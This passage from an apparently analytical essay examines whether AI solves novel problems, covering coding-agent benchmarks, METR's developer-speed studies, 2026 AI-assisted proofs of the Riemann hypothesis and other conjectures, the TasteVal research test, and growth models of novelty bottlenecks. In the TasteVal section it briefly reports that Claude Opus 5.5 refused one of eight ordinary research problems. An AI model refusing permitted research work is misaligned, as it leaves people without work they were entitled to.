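| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November 2026, Anthropic reported an average score of 49.1% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. These averages understate how many changes passed, because even an acceptable change can lose points for style. If passing changes scored 90% on average, a score of 45.5% would mean that about half of all changes passed.

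Cognition says that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but have difficulty working out what the user wants, respecting unstated constraints, and anticipating the long-term effects of a change. For example, a developer may ask an agent to fix a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. A thorough agent would fix both. The second fix is no more novel than the first, but the agent has to realize that it is necessary. Developers also expect an agent to reuse a project's existing code without being told to.

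In a test at the University of California, Berkeley, agents had to replace the deleted key code of 48 published computer science papers with code that outperformed the original. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of them, or 58% (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). The model did at least as well at improving on research code as at making changes that a maintainer would accept, perhaps because the research tasks had a clear measure of success. The comparison is rough because the two tests are scored differently and the model may have seen some of the papers in training.

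Missing context can look like novelty, because a project's unwritten customs are new to an AI agent even if every developer on the team knows them. A developer can supply missing context by explaining the customs to the agent, but a novel problem remains hard even after everyone has explained everything they know.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff do such tasks regularly, but the models had to gather context and use tools much as an employee would. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). This doesn't mean that they completed 65% of the tasks. A research article that meets two-thirds of an editor's requirements may take longer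 to repair than to write again. In a later test, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still did not meet the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*).

### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

A 2025 experiment seemed to show that AI was of little use for difficult professional work. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

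Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Most studies have found the opposite effect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and 15% to 30% in field experiments.

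METR thought AI slowed the developers down because they overestimated it and so relied on it too much, and because they lost time checking and correcting unreliable suggestions, fewer than 44% of which they accepted. Their projects were also large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge that they had built up over an average of about five years working on them. Another possible reading is that the tasks were novel and the AI had no similar solutions to draw on, but this was not one of METR's explanations.

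METR also found that AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well. This is hard to reconcile with the first reading, at least if a novel task means one that is new to the developer. Someone who already knows which line to change gains little from an assistant and still has to explain the task and read its answer. The study had only 16 developers, so comparisons between types of task are not very reliable, but the pattern resembles the one at the software company's support desk, where the assistant helped most with problems a worker had rarely met. That assistant was trained on the firm's records, whereas the developers' AI had no comparable record of what they knew.

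The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began a similar study in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first study finished tasks about 18% faster with AI (confidence interval 38% faster to 9% slower), and new participants were about 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower), though both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

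METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and not affect the others. AI would save 25% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the study will find no benefit. METR later had trouble measuring the models themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

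### Which tasks people give to AI

People may learn from experience which tasks AI does well, so what they use it for is another kind of evidence. If AI were useful mainly for routine work, we would expect people to use it mostly for routine tasks. Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, tested this with data on four million conversations with Claude, which Anthropic had matched to tasks in the US government's occupational database. They had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each task from 1 to 10 on 35 traits, and compared the ratings with the task's share of conversations.

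| Trait of the task | Rank correlation with use of Claude |
|---|---|
| Generating ideas | +0.173 |
| Processing information | +0.157 |
| Originality of the result | +0.151 |
| Frequent repetition | −0.131 |
| Predictable results | −0.135 |

Routine tasks drew slightly less use than other tasks, but all the correlations are weak. The strongest, 0.173, corresponds to about 3% of the variation in how tasks rank by use. Just 5% of tasks account for 59% of conversations. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the tasks into three groups. The group they called "dynamic problem solving" had about a third more use per task than procedural and analytical work, mainly because of a small number of very popular tasks.

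The low use for routine tasks has several possible explanations. Ordinary software already does many of these tasks, and firms that automate the rest may connect a model directly to their systems, which would not show up as a conversation. The data also seem to leave out tasks that nobody brought to Claude, since even the least used task has some conversations. And the shares aren't adjusted for how many people do each task, so a task that a million people do could attract more conversations than one that a thousand people do, even if AI is less useful for the more common task.

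Generating ideas is also different from solving novel problems. A shop owner who asks for 20 slogans for a summer sale wants something original, but thousands of similar slogans already exist. Among the creative traits, a need for innovation predicted AI use much less well than generating ideas did. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that people use AI more for brainstorming than for developing an idea into something that works. The data also don't show whether the answers were good. Someone with a novel problem may start ten conversations with Claude because the first nine failed, and each would count as more use of AI for that task.

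## Whether AI can solve problems that nobody has solved

AI agents often fail at familiar work, but AI might still solve problems that nobody has solved. We would expect it to fail at such problems if it only interpolates. Before 2026, AI had solved hardly any open problems that mathematicians considered important, so the evidence came mainly from small artificial tests.

### Altered tasks and unfamiliar puzzles

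In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 on arithmetic, chess, programming and other familiar tasks, both in their usual form and with a rule changed. In one altered task, GPT-4 had to add in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, so 38 + 25 is 64 rather than 63. It added almost perfectly in base 10 but made far more mistakes in base 9, although the procedure is otherwise the same. It still did better than chance on the altered tasks, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

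ARC-AGI, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing earlier puzzles should help little. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power.

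The organizers released harder puzzles in 2025, and by early 2026 the best models could solve most of those too. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the goal, and their score depends on how many moves they need compared with people. Leading models scored below 1% at launch, but much stronger models have appeared since.

Critics had good evidence from these tests about the models of the time. But later models scored higher on the first two versions, so the early low scores can't have reflected a permanent limit. High scores are not conclusive either, because companies can train their models on similar puzzles. An open problem is a better test in this respect, since no training data can contain its solution.

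### How much people steered the 2026 proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for that count is off by at most about 1.1 million. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it within a day.

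Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two lines of thought from a simplified version of the problem, and guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work for the full problem. Claude then contributed dozens of surprising steps and "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. So a specialist chose the direction but could not have dictated the proof. The letter's timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on October 6 to November 16, less than six weeks.

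AI needed less help with a famous question in computer science. In the puzzle 3-SAT, the solver sets each of *n* variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Cleverer methods replace *n* in the exponent with a fraction of *n*, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method could make this fraction shrink toward zero as *n* grows. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 by finding such a method. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

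In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on problems without special structure. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

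All three cases depended on mathematicians and computer scientists, who had stated the problems precisely and agreed that they were worth solving. A firm with falling sales has no precise problem statement to give an AI. The firm may not know whether the cause is the price, the product or the sales staff.

### Which ideas were new

The Riemann proof derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov developed for a similar problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To prove an upper limit on the number of points of a certain kind, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 such points. But if each point is a zero of multiplicity 10, meaning that it counts as a zero ten times, as 2 does for (*x* − 2)^10, there can be at most 100.

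Multiplicity is hard to find among whole numbers because mathematicians detect it in polynomials by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude imitated differentiation with theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. They applied many of these lifts in a chain, and Claude suggested using √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to one million would need 1,000 lifts.

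According to Alpöge, Stepanov's method was already known, but some simple ideas from Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves, were new. Theta lifts were also known, but using such a long chain of them seems to have been new. This list may change as mathematicians study the proof. McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no human has read through the proof's 17 million lines, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

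Mathematicians better understand an earlier AI proof, of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof was one of 377 results that OpenAI announced on October 6. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected that a proof would require new concepts, but the AI instead found hidden connections between old ones. The proof relied partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn pioneered, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

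Other AI proofs have a similar history. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can predict infinite speeds. Scientific American reports that the AI used an approach the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. In May of that year, AI had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The blogger vzocca writes in *A Discovery by Accident?* that every technique in the disproof already existed and only the combination was new.

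In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games and left the stronger version open. Yuen later tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger version without much progress. Yuen recounts in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI had a proof about a month after that attempt. The proof started where Yuen's paper stopped and added techniques that specialists in two other fields probably knew between them. A person could have combined the same methods, but would have had to know all three fields or find the right collaborators.

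In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this breadth by mapping five computer-checked proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread across about 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically, mostly by file and result names. Only two of the five proofs are AI proofs, and a long proof may cover more fields simply because it is long. The map is consistent with what mathematicians have said about AI proofs but adds little evidence.

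By the definitions used here, these were novel problems that AI solved largely by recombination. The known parts of the quasi-Riemann proof were available, but nobody knew that they would fit together. As with patents, most of the difficulty lay in finding a combination that worked. Critics may therefore be right that AI depends heavily on known methods, but this doesn't mean it can't solve problems that are new to the world.

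The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede doubt that results like these should count as proofs. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not done so. Mathematicians have good reason to care about insight, since they often value a proof more for its ideas than for its conclusion. Insight matters less for much paid work, since a delivery company, for example, can use a shorter route without understanding why it is shorter.

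### Choosing what to try

People often assume that deciding what to try will remain a human task even if AI can do the technical work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of the ability to make such decisions. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing which text to train a model on, and kept them private so that no solutions would be online. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

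The person or model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results. In every case, the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and it was not told whether its instructions came from a person. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip and 120 hours in total. At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard.

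Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). If the best expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would typically have reached it in about 17. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The average covers seven of the eight problems, because the model refused to do one.

A ratio of 2.3 measures how quickly the model made progress, not how much better its final results were. Progress on such problems usually slows, so a small advantage can save a lot of time. Suppose the expert achieves 95% of the final improvement in the first 15 hours and spends 25 more on the last 5%. A model that is about 5% ahead after 15 hours has matched the score that took the expert 40 hours, which makes it 2.7 times as efficient. This may explain why the efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months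 since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model search the literature and label how original the final solutions were. It labeled 540 solutions by AI models and all the experts' solutions.

| Label | Meaning | Experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | An existing recipe with adjusted settings | 20% | Most solutions in the least efficient attempts |
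| Composed | Known parts in a combination not in the literature | 72% | Most solutions in attempts at least half as efficient as the best expert |
| Modified | A known part with its structure changed | 8% | Rare until recent models |
| Invented | A new part that is not in the literature | 0% | 0% |

The labeling model also checked about 1,600 experiments from the best AI attempts, including failed ones, and found no inventions there either. The experts also invented nothing, so the test gives no sign that people had a kind of originality that the models lacked. The problems may have rewarded careful combination more than invention, or 40 hours of computing may have been too little for a risky idea to succeed.

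The experts were better at some parts of the work. The best of them first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. Repeating experiments is a standard statistical precaution, so the model failed at a familiar problem rather than a novel one.

*TasteVal* does not measure the ability to pick a problem worth solving, and the evidence on that ability is less favorable to AI. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI's research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

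Anthropic tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' verdicts on 60% of 92 pairs, whereas human researchers would agree on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. But the 77% may overstate how much skill there is to match. Before researchers discussed the proposals and left out the ones they were unsure about, they agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time, which makes it hard to say what a model should learn.

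### What automatic checking explains

There are two ways to read the 2026 results. The first is that AI can do more than rework what it has seen, and mathematics is where this became obvious first. The mathematician Kit Yates leans towards this reading. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' version of Move 37, the move with which AlphaGo astonished Go experts in 2016. Yates thinks we will see the proof as the moment when AI overtook people in arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

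The second reading is that the proofs are correct, but that AI could find them because its attempts were checked automatically. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 500 chance of being right. In 1,000 independent attempts, the AI has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, and a perfect checker would identify any correct answer. Without a checker, the AI would have about two correct answers on average and no way to tell which they were. Even a checker that wrongly accepted only 1% of failures would pass about ten wrong answers along with the two right ones. Checking can also help during training, because a model can practice on problems and learn from the attempts that pass.

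In an earlier search of this kind, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude instead proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant points, called zeros, lie where the hypothesis puts them, a larger share than had been proven before. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 other copies of itself vet the approaches.

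According to Anthropic's record of the 54-hour session, Claude told its copies, as one check, to test each argument on a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. If the argument seemed to work there too, it had to contain a mistake. Such a test can reject a bad idea with little effort, long before anyone has a complete proof, and few business plans can be tested in a similar way.

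Checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because a checker only rejects bad ideas, and there can be too many to check. If a proof needs 20 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each, there are 10²⁰ possible paths. Checking a billion paths a second would still take about 3,000 years. Zador compares the Riemann proof to the brute-force search with which the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but a search this large succeeds only if something guides it toward good choices. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain of theta lifts seems to have been such a choice. Checking may have helped train the ability to make such choices, but a model that uses this ability on a new problem is still generalizing.

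The two readings make different predictions about work outside mathematics.

| Problem | How an answer could be checked | If the premise is simply wrong | If success depends on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program run faster | Run it, in seconds or minutes | AI does well soon | AI does well soon |
| Finding a drug for an untreated disease | Laboratory tests and trials, over years | AI's first candidates become much better than people's | AI produces many candidates, and testing limits progress |
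| Deciding which product to launch | Sales, after years and with many other causes | AI soon chooses better than managers | AI offers plausible plans but chooses no better than managers |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that can definitely be tested. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar prediction for the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect AI to make recombining existing knowledge almost free, leaving people's time for verifying the results as the scarce resource. In their model, AI takes over the measurable tasks, whether or not they are routine. They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because firms may use the results anyway. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the freelance projects, where an AI judge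 accepted far more work than people did.

*TasteVal* includes a small direct test of how much checking matters. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, so the models no longer knew exactly what counted as success or how well they were doing. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the best expert's, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models because the experts had been able to see their scores.

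If the drop is real, checking matters a lot, but lacking a way to check may only delay AI. Efficiency on these problems has been doubling every three months, so losing half of it would set a model back by about three months. The models also built their own substitute test in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which often predicted the real scores poorly. Models may therefore get better at making checkers as their other skills improve.

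But there was still a hidden score, and the models had rough information about what it measured. Many business problems are even less like mathematics. The second reading therefore seems the better guide to where AI will solve novel problems first, though the first is right that relying on known methods does not rule out solving them. Firms can create checks for some of the problems in between. A retailer can test a new layout in ten stores and compare their sales with those of ten others. A firm cannot test a merger with a competitor this way, because the merger happens only once and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

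## From the share of novel work to economic transformation

If AI solves novel problems mainly where answers are easy to check, people will have to keep solving the rest, which could limit how much the economy can produce. Suppose that 90 of 100 workers do familiar work, 10 solve novel problems, and every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If AI does all the familiar work for free, the 90 can join the 10. Ten times as many people then solve novel problems, so the economy can produce at most ten times as much.

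More generally, if a fraction *n* of labor is novel and only people can do it, output can rise to at most 1/*n* times its original level. Computer scientists use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program can run when only part of it can use extra processors.

| Novelty share of labor | Largest possible rise in output | Growth per year over 20 years | Growth per year over 50 years |
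|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 12% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 3.3-fold | 6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 3.5% | 1.4% |

If AI took over the familiar work in 20 years, growth could fall within the 3% to 5% a year required by one threshold for transformative AI, even with a novelty share of 50%. If it took 50 years, growth would be in that range only for the 10% share. The speed at which AI spreads therefore matters about as much as the share of work that is novel. In every case, the extra growth stops once AI has taken over the familiar work.

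### What the calculation leaves out

AI costs money to run. If it does familiar work at a tenth of the cost of people, and 10% of work is novel, the cost of producing the original output falls to 0.1 + 0.9/10, or 0.19 of what it was. Output can then rise 5.3-fold, instead of the tenfold rise that free AI would allow. The cost of AI matters most when very little work is novel. With a novelty share of 1%, free AI would allow a hundredfold rise, but AI at a tenth of the cost of people would allow only a ninefold one.

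The freed workers also have to be able to solve novel problems. If none of the 90 can, output does not rise, because the same 10 people still limit it. If half of them can, output rises to 5.5 times its original level, and if a tenth can, it rises to 1.9 times. Catalini and colleagues worry that AI could shrink the supply of such people over time. Experts build much of their judgment through years of entry-level work, and AI may take over that work first.

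Physical work may limit AI's effect on output more than novel work does. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that AI could do the work that takes up 40.2% of US labor time, and most of the rest was familiar work that machines could not yet do physically. If AI made that 40.2% free and people kept doing everything else, output could rise only 1.7-fold, or about 2.6% a year over 20 years. Better robots would raise this limit even if AI became no better at novel problems.

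The calculation also assumes that people go on making the same things. Output per person has risen far more than fivefold since 1800, which is the limit the formula would have given if machines were going to take over 80% of the work done then. It rose further because machines also helped with the remaining work and people invented new products. New products could lower the novelty share if AI can make most of them, or raise it if each one brings unsolved problems.

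### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies similar reasoning to a person who directs AI agents. A task consists of *E* small decisions, and the person's effort *H* has four parts:

*H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*_d) × *E*

Here ν is the fraction of decisions the person has to specify because the agent cannot guess them. The other three terms are the effort per decision of checking the agent's work, correcting its mistakes and breaking the task into pieces. If the four terms add up to 0.2, a task with 1,000 decisions takes as much human effort as making 200 decisions without the agent, and a task with 2,000 takes as much as making 400.

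The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang describes what would happen if each one failed.

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One instruction can settle many decisions, so effort may grow somewhat more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, in constant proportions | The agent gets some decisions partly right, but effort still grows in proportion to the task |
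| Someone has to inspect the output to check it | Automatic tests or formal proofs can make checking almost free |
| The person knows what they want and tells the agent | Exploratory work needs even more human attention, while an agent with its own goals needs no instructions |
| The agent does not learn during the task | The agent needs fewer and fewer instructions as it goes |

Liang concludes that better agents reduce the coefficient (the sum in the brackets) but not the scaling, so a task twice as large still takes twice as much of the person's effort. That effort stops growing with the size of the task only if all four terms reach zero, in which case the person gives one instruction and does nothing more.

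In one simulation where 30% of decisions are novel, the person's effort is 0.84 per decision. It falls to 0.36 with an agent that makes fewer mistakes and corrects most of them itself, and 0.30 of that is the effort of telling the agent what to do. But effort stays proportional to the task only because the assumptions require it, as Liang acknowledges by calling the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The simulations therefore illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it.

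The economy could still be transformed even if the scaling stayed the same. If the coefficient fell from 1 to 0.1, each person could complete ten times as much work. Liang calls this an enormous gain but expects a sustained improvement, comparable to electricity or computing, rather than explosive growth.

A larger problem for our purposes is that ν measures how much the agent cannot guess about what the user wants, not how much of a task consists of novel problems. A decorator knows how to paint a kitchen but cannot guess which color the owner would like, so the color counts as novel in Liang's model. The Riemann hypothesis is the reverse case. Nobody knows how to prove it, but the request fits in one sentence and a computer can check a proof.

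METR found that developers worked more slowly with AI, which Liang attributes to the novelty of their tasks. That explanation is plausible if "novel" includes tasks that depend on a project's unwritten customs, but not if it means problems that were new to the developers.

Liang also uses Amdahl's law to explain a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific labor is routine and 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, science can go at most ten times faster, so a century's progress takes at least ten years. But Liang assumes the 90/10 split without measuring it. The minimum would be 20 years with an 80/20 split and five years with a 95/5 split.

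Moving the freed workers to the novel part of a project may not speed it up much, because larger teams spend more time coordinating. In Liang's example, a project without AI finishes fastest with a team of 100. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, it finishes fastest with a team of 18. Total human effort falls by about 90%, but the project finishes only 45% sooner. These figures depend on invented coordination costs. The other 82 people can start different projects, so the limited speedup matters most for work that has to happen in sequence, such as a chain of discoveries.

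### What happens if AI takes the hard problems too

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal and colleagues drop the assumption that only people can solve novel problems. Their model includes routine workers, human geniuses and an unlimited supply of AI geniuses. Both kinds of genius work out exact answers at a cost that rises with a problem's distance from existing knowledge, and the AI geniuses are no more efficient at this than the human ones.

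At first, managers leave routine workers where they are. AI answers the less distant questions that human geniuses used to answer, along with questions that nobody had time for, and the human geniuses move to the most distant ones. Later, managers also compare AI with routine workers. AI replaces all the routine workers if its difficulty of creating knowledge, η_AI, is at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the tolerance for error.

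For example, when *q* is 0.4, AI takes over all routine work if η_AI is at most 6.25. If η_AI is 10, routine workers keep only the questions at distances between 0.25 and 0.4, which are the hardest they can handle. AI needs almost no resources to work out an exact answer close to existing knowledge, so doing that is better than making a good guess. AI that can solve novel problems could therefore replace people in familiar work before it replaces them in the most novel work.

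We can learn little from the model about how much the economy could grow, because it has a fixed set of questions, each worth at most 1. Suppose *q* is 0.4 and there are no human geniuses. Routine workers then produce an average value of 0.40 per question, and an AI with η_AI of 4 raises this to 0.67. Even a perfect AI could raise it only to 1, so larger gains would require more questions worth answering.

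In a comment on the paper, Garicano lets the number of problems vary. A business need becomes a problem that AI can work on only after someone has specified it, supplied the data and arranged for somebody to check the result. Garicano calls the cost of these steps the packaging cost, *C*. AI solves a fraction *z* of the problems it receives, and each solution is worth 1.

If *C* is 0.3 and *z* is 0.8, each new problem brings in more than it costs to package, so entrepreneurs keep creating problems until all the available computing power is in use. People's time keeps its value because it saves computing power. If *C* is 0.9 instead, nobody creates new problems. If there is also more computing power than the existing problems need, and AI can work without people, then everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. All three conditions are necessary for this outcome, and none depends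 on how novel the problems are. For example, a firm may have thousands of familiar problems that AI could solve but that cost too much to describe.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) studies how firms would reorganize. In its model, workers pass problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people, called solvers, and firms can use AI agents in either role.

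If each AI agent attempts one problem a day, solves 80% of them, and passes the rest to an expert who spends a tenth of a day on each, one expert can support 50 agents. If the agents learn to solve 90%, the same expert can support 100. Halving the share of problems that need an expert doubles the output per expert, as in the 1/*n* calculation. But the experts in this model already know how to solve the problems they receive, so an economy could have this bottleneck even if it had no novel problems.

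The effects on people depend on what the AI knows and whether it can work alone.

| Type of AI | How people's work changes | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as ordinary workers | More people become solvers | The most knowledgeable, while the least knowledgeable lose |
| Works alone, knows as much as solvers | Some solvers return to routine work | Both the least and the most knowledgeable |
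| Can only advise people | People still attempt every problem | The least knowledgeable |

The last row fits the software company's support desk, where an AI assistant could only advise workers and helped the weakest most. Ide and Talamàs find that total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a rule that requires a person to handle every case would reduce inequality but also lower total output.

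### Acemoglu's much smaller estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have far less effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates that it will raise total factor productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving to get this figure.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | About 20% | Ratings of what language models could help with |
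| Share of those that firms would find profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labor costs on those tasks | 27% | The average of two early experiments with AI assistants |
| Saving in total costs on those tasks | 14.4% | Labor makes up a little over half of costs |

The first two inputs give 4.6% of tasks, and multiplying that by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu lowers the result to 0.53% because some of the tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success, which would make them harder for AI to learn. This adjustment is the part of the estimate most closely related to novelty, and it changes the result much less than the other inputs do.

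One of the two experiments tested the support-desk assistant, which could only advise workers. AI that finishes a task alone could save much more labor. If AI instead halved the labor needed for the work that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga consider within its reach, which takes up 40.2% of labor time, and all firms adopted it, the same method would give a productivity gain of about 11%. If firms adopted it for only 23% of that work, the gain would be about 2.5%.

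Even an 11% gain over ten years is about 1% a year, which would roughly double ordinary productivity growth but not transform the economy. Halving the labor on less than half of all work cannot do more than that. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore too low for current AI if firms adopt it widely, but his method shows how much automation a transformation would need. The method leaves out any speed-up in research, which Acemoglu did not expect to matter much within ten years.

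### More code, but not many more products

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who started using AI tools between 2022 and 2026. They compared each with a similar developer from a year earlier, before most people had the same tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

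| What the researchers counted | Increase after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 1,600% |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions that people can use) | 30% |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues summarize this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another and is zero if the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. They estimate it at 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort.

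Their model also limits how much output can grow in a stage of production when AI's contribution becomes unlimited but human effort stays fixed. If the human share is *s* and the elasticity is σ, output can rise by at most a factor of *s*^(σ/(σ − 1)). With *s* at 10% and σ at 0.25, the limit is about 2.2-fold, much lower than the tenfold limit from the 1/*n* calculation, because nobody moves to the human part of the work. If ten times as many people did that part, the limit would be about 22-fold, which is higher than tenfold because abundant code can replace a little of the human effort.

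These human stages are bottlenecks, but they don't necessarily involve novel problems, since an experienced developer has reviewed hundreds of similar changes. People may also have little need for more software. New apps have appeared faster in most of the four online stores the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store. That could also be because the apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so some may have adopted it just as they were about to write more code anyway.

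A single company can get more from AI than these averages suggest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business software company that gave its engineers AI tools without limits on use. In June 2025, its technology chief asked them to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

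Output per developer rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice, nearly doubling after ten months. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The added changes were larger and more often new features or bug fixes, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The gains were large in newer projects and almost absent in old ones, possibly because old code depends on more unwritten knowledge.

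The bottleneck moved to review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, software soon reviewed more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the lighter review did no obvious harm during the study. The researchers treat the company as close to a best case, and they had no data on whether customers got a better product.

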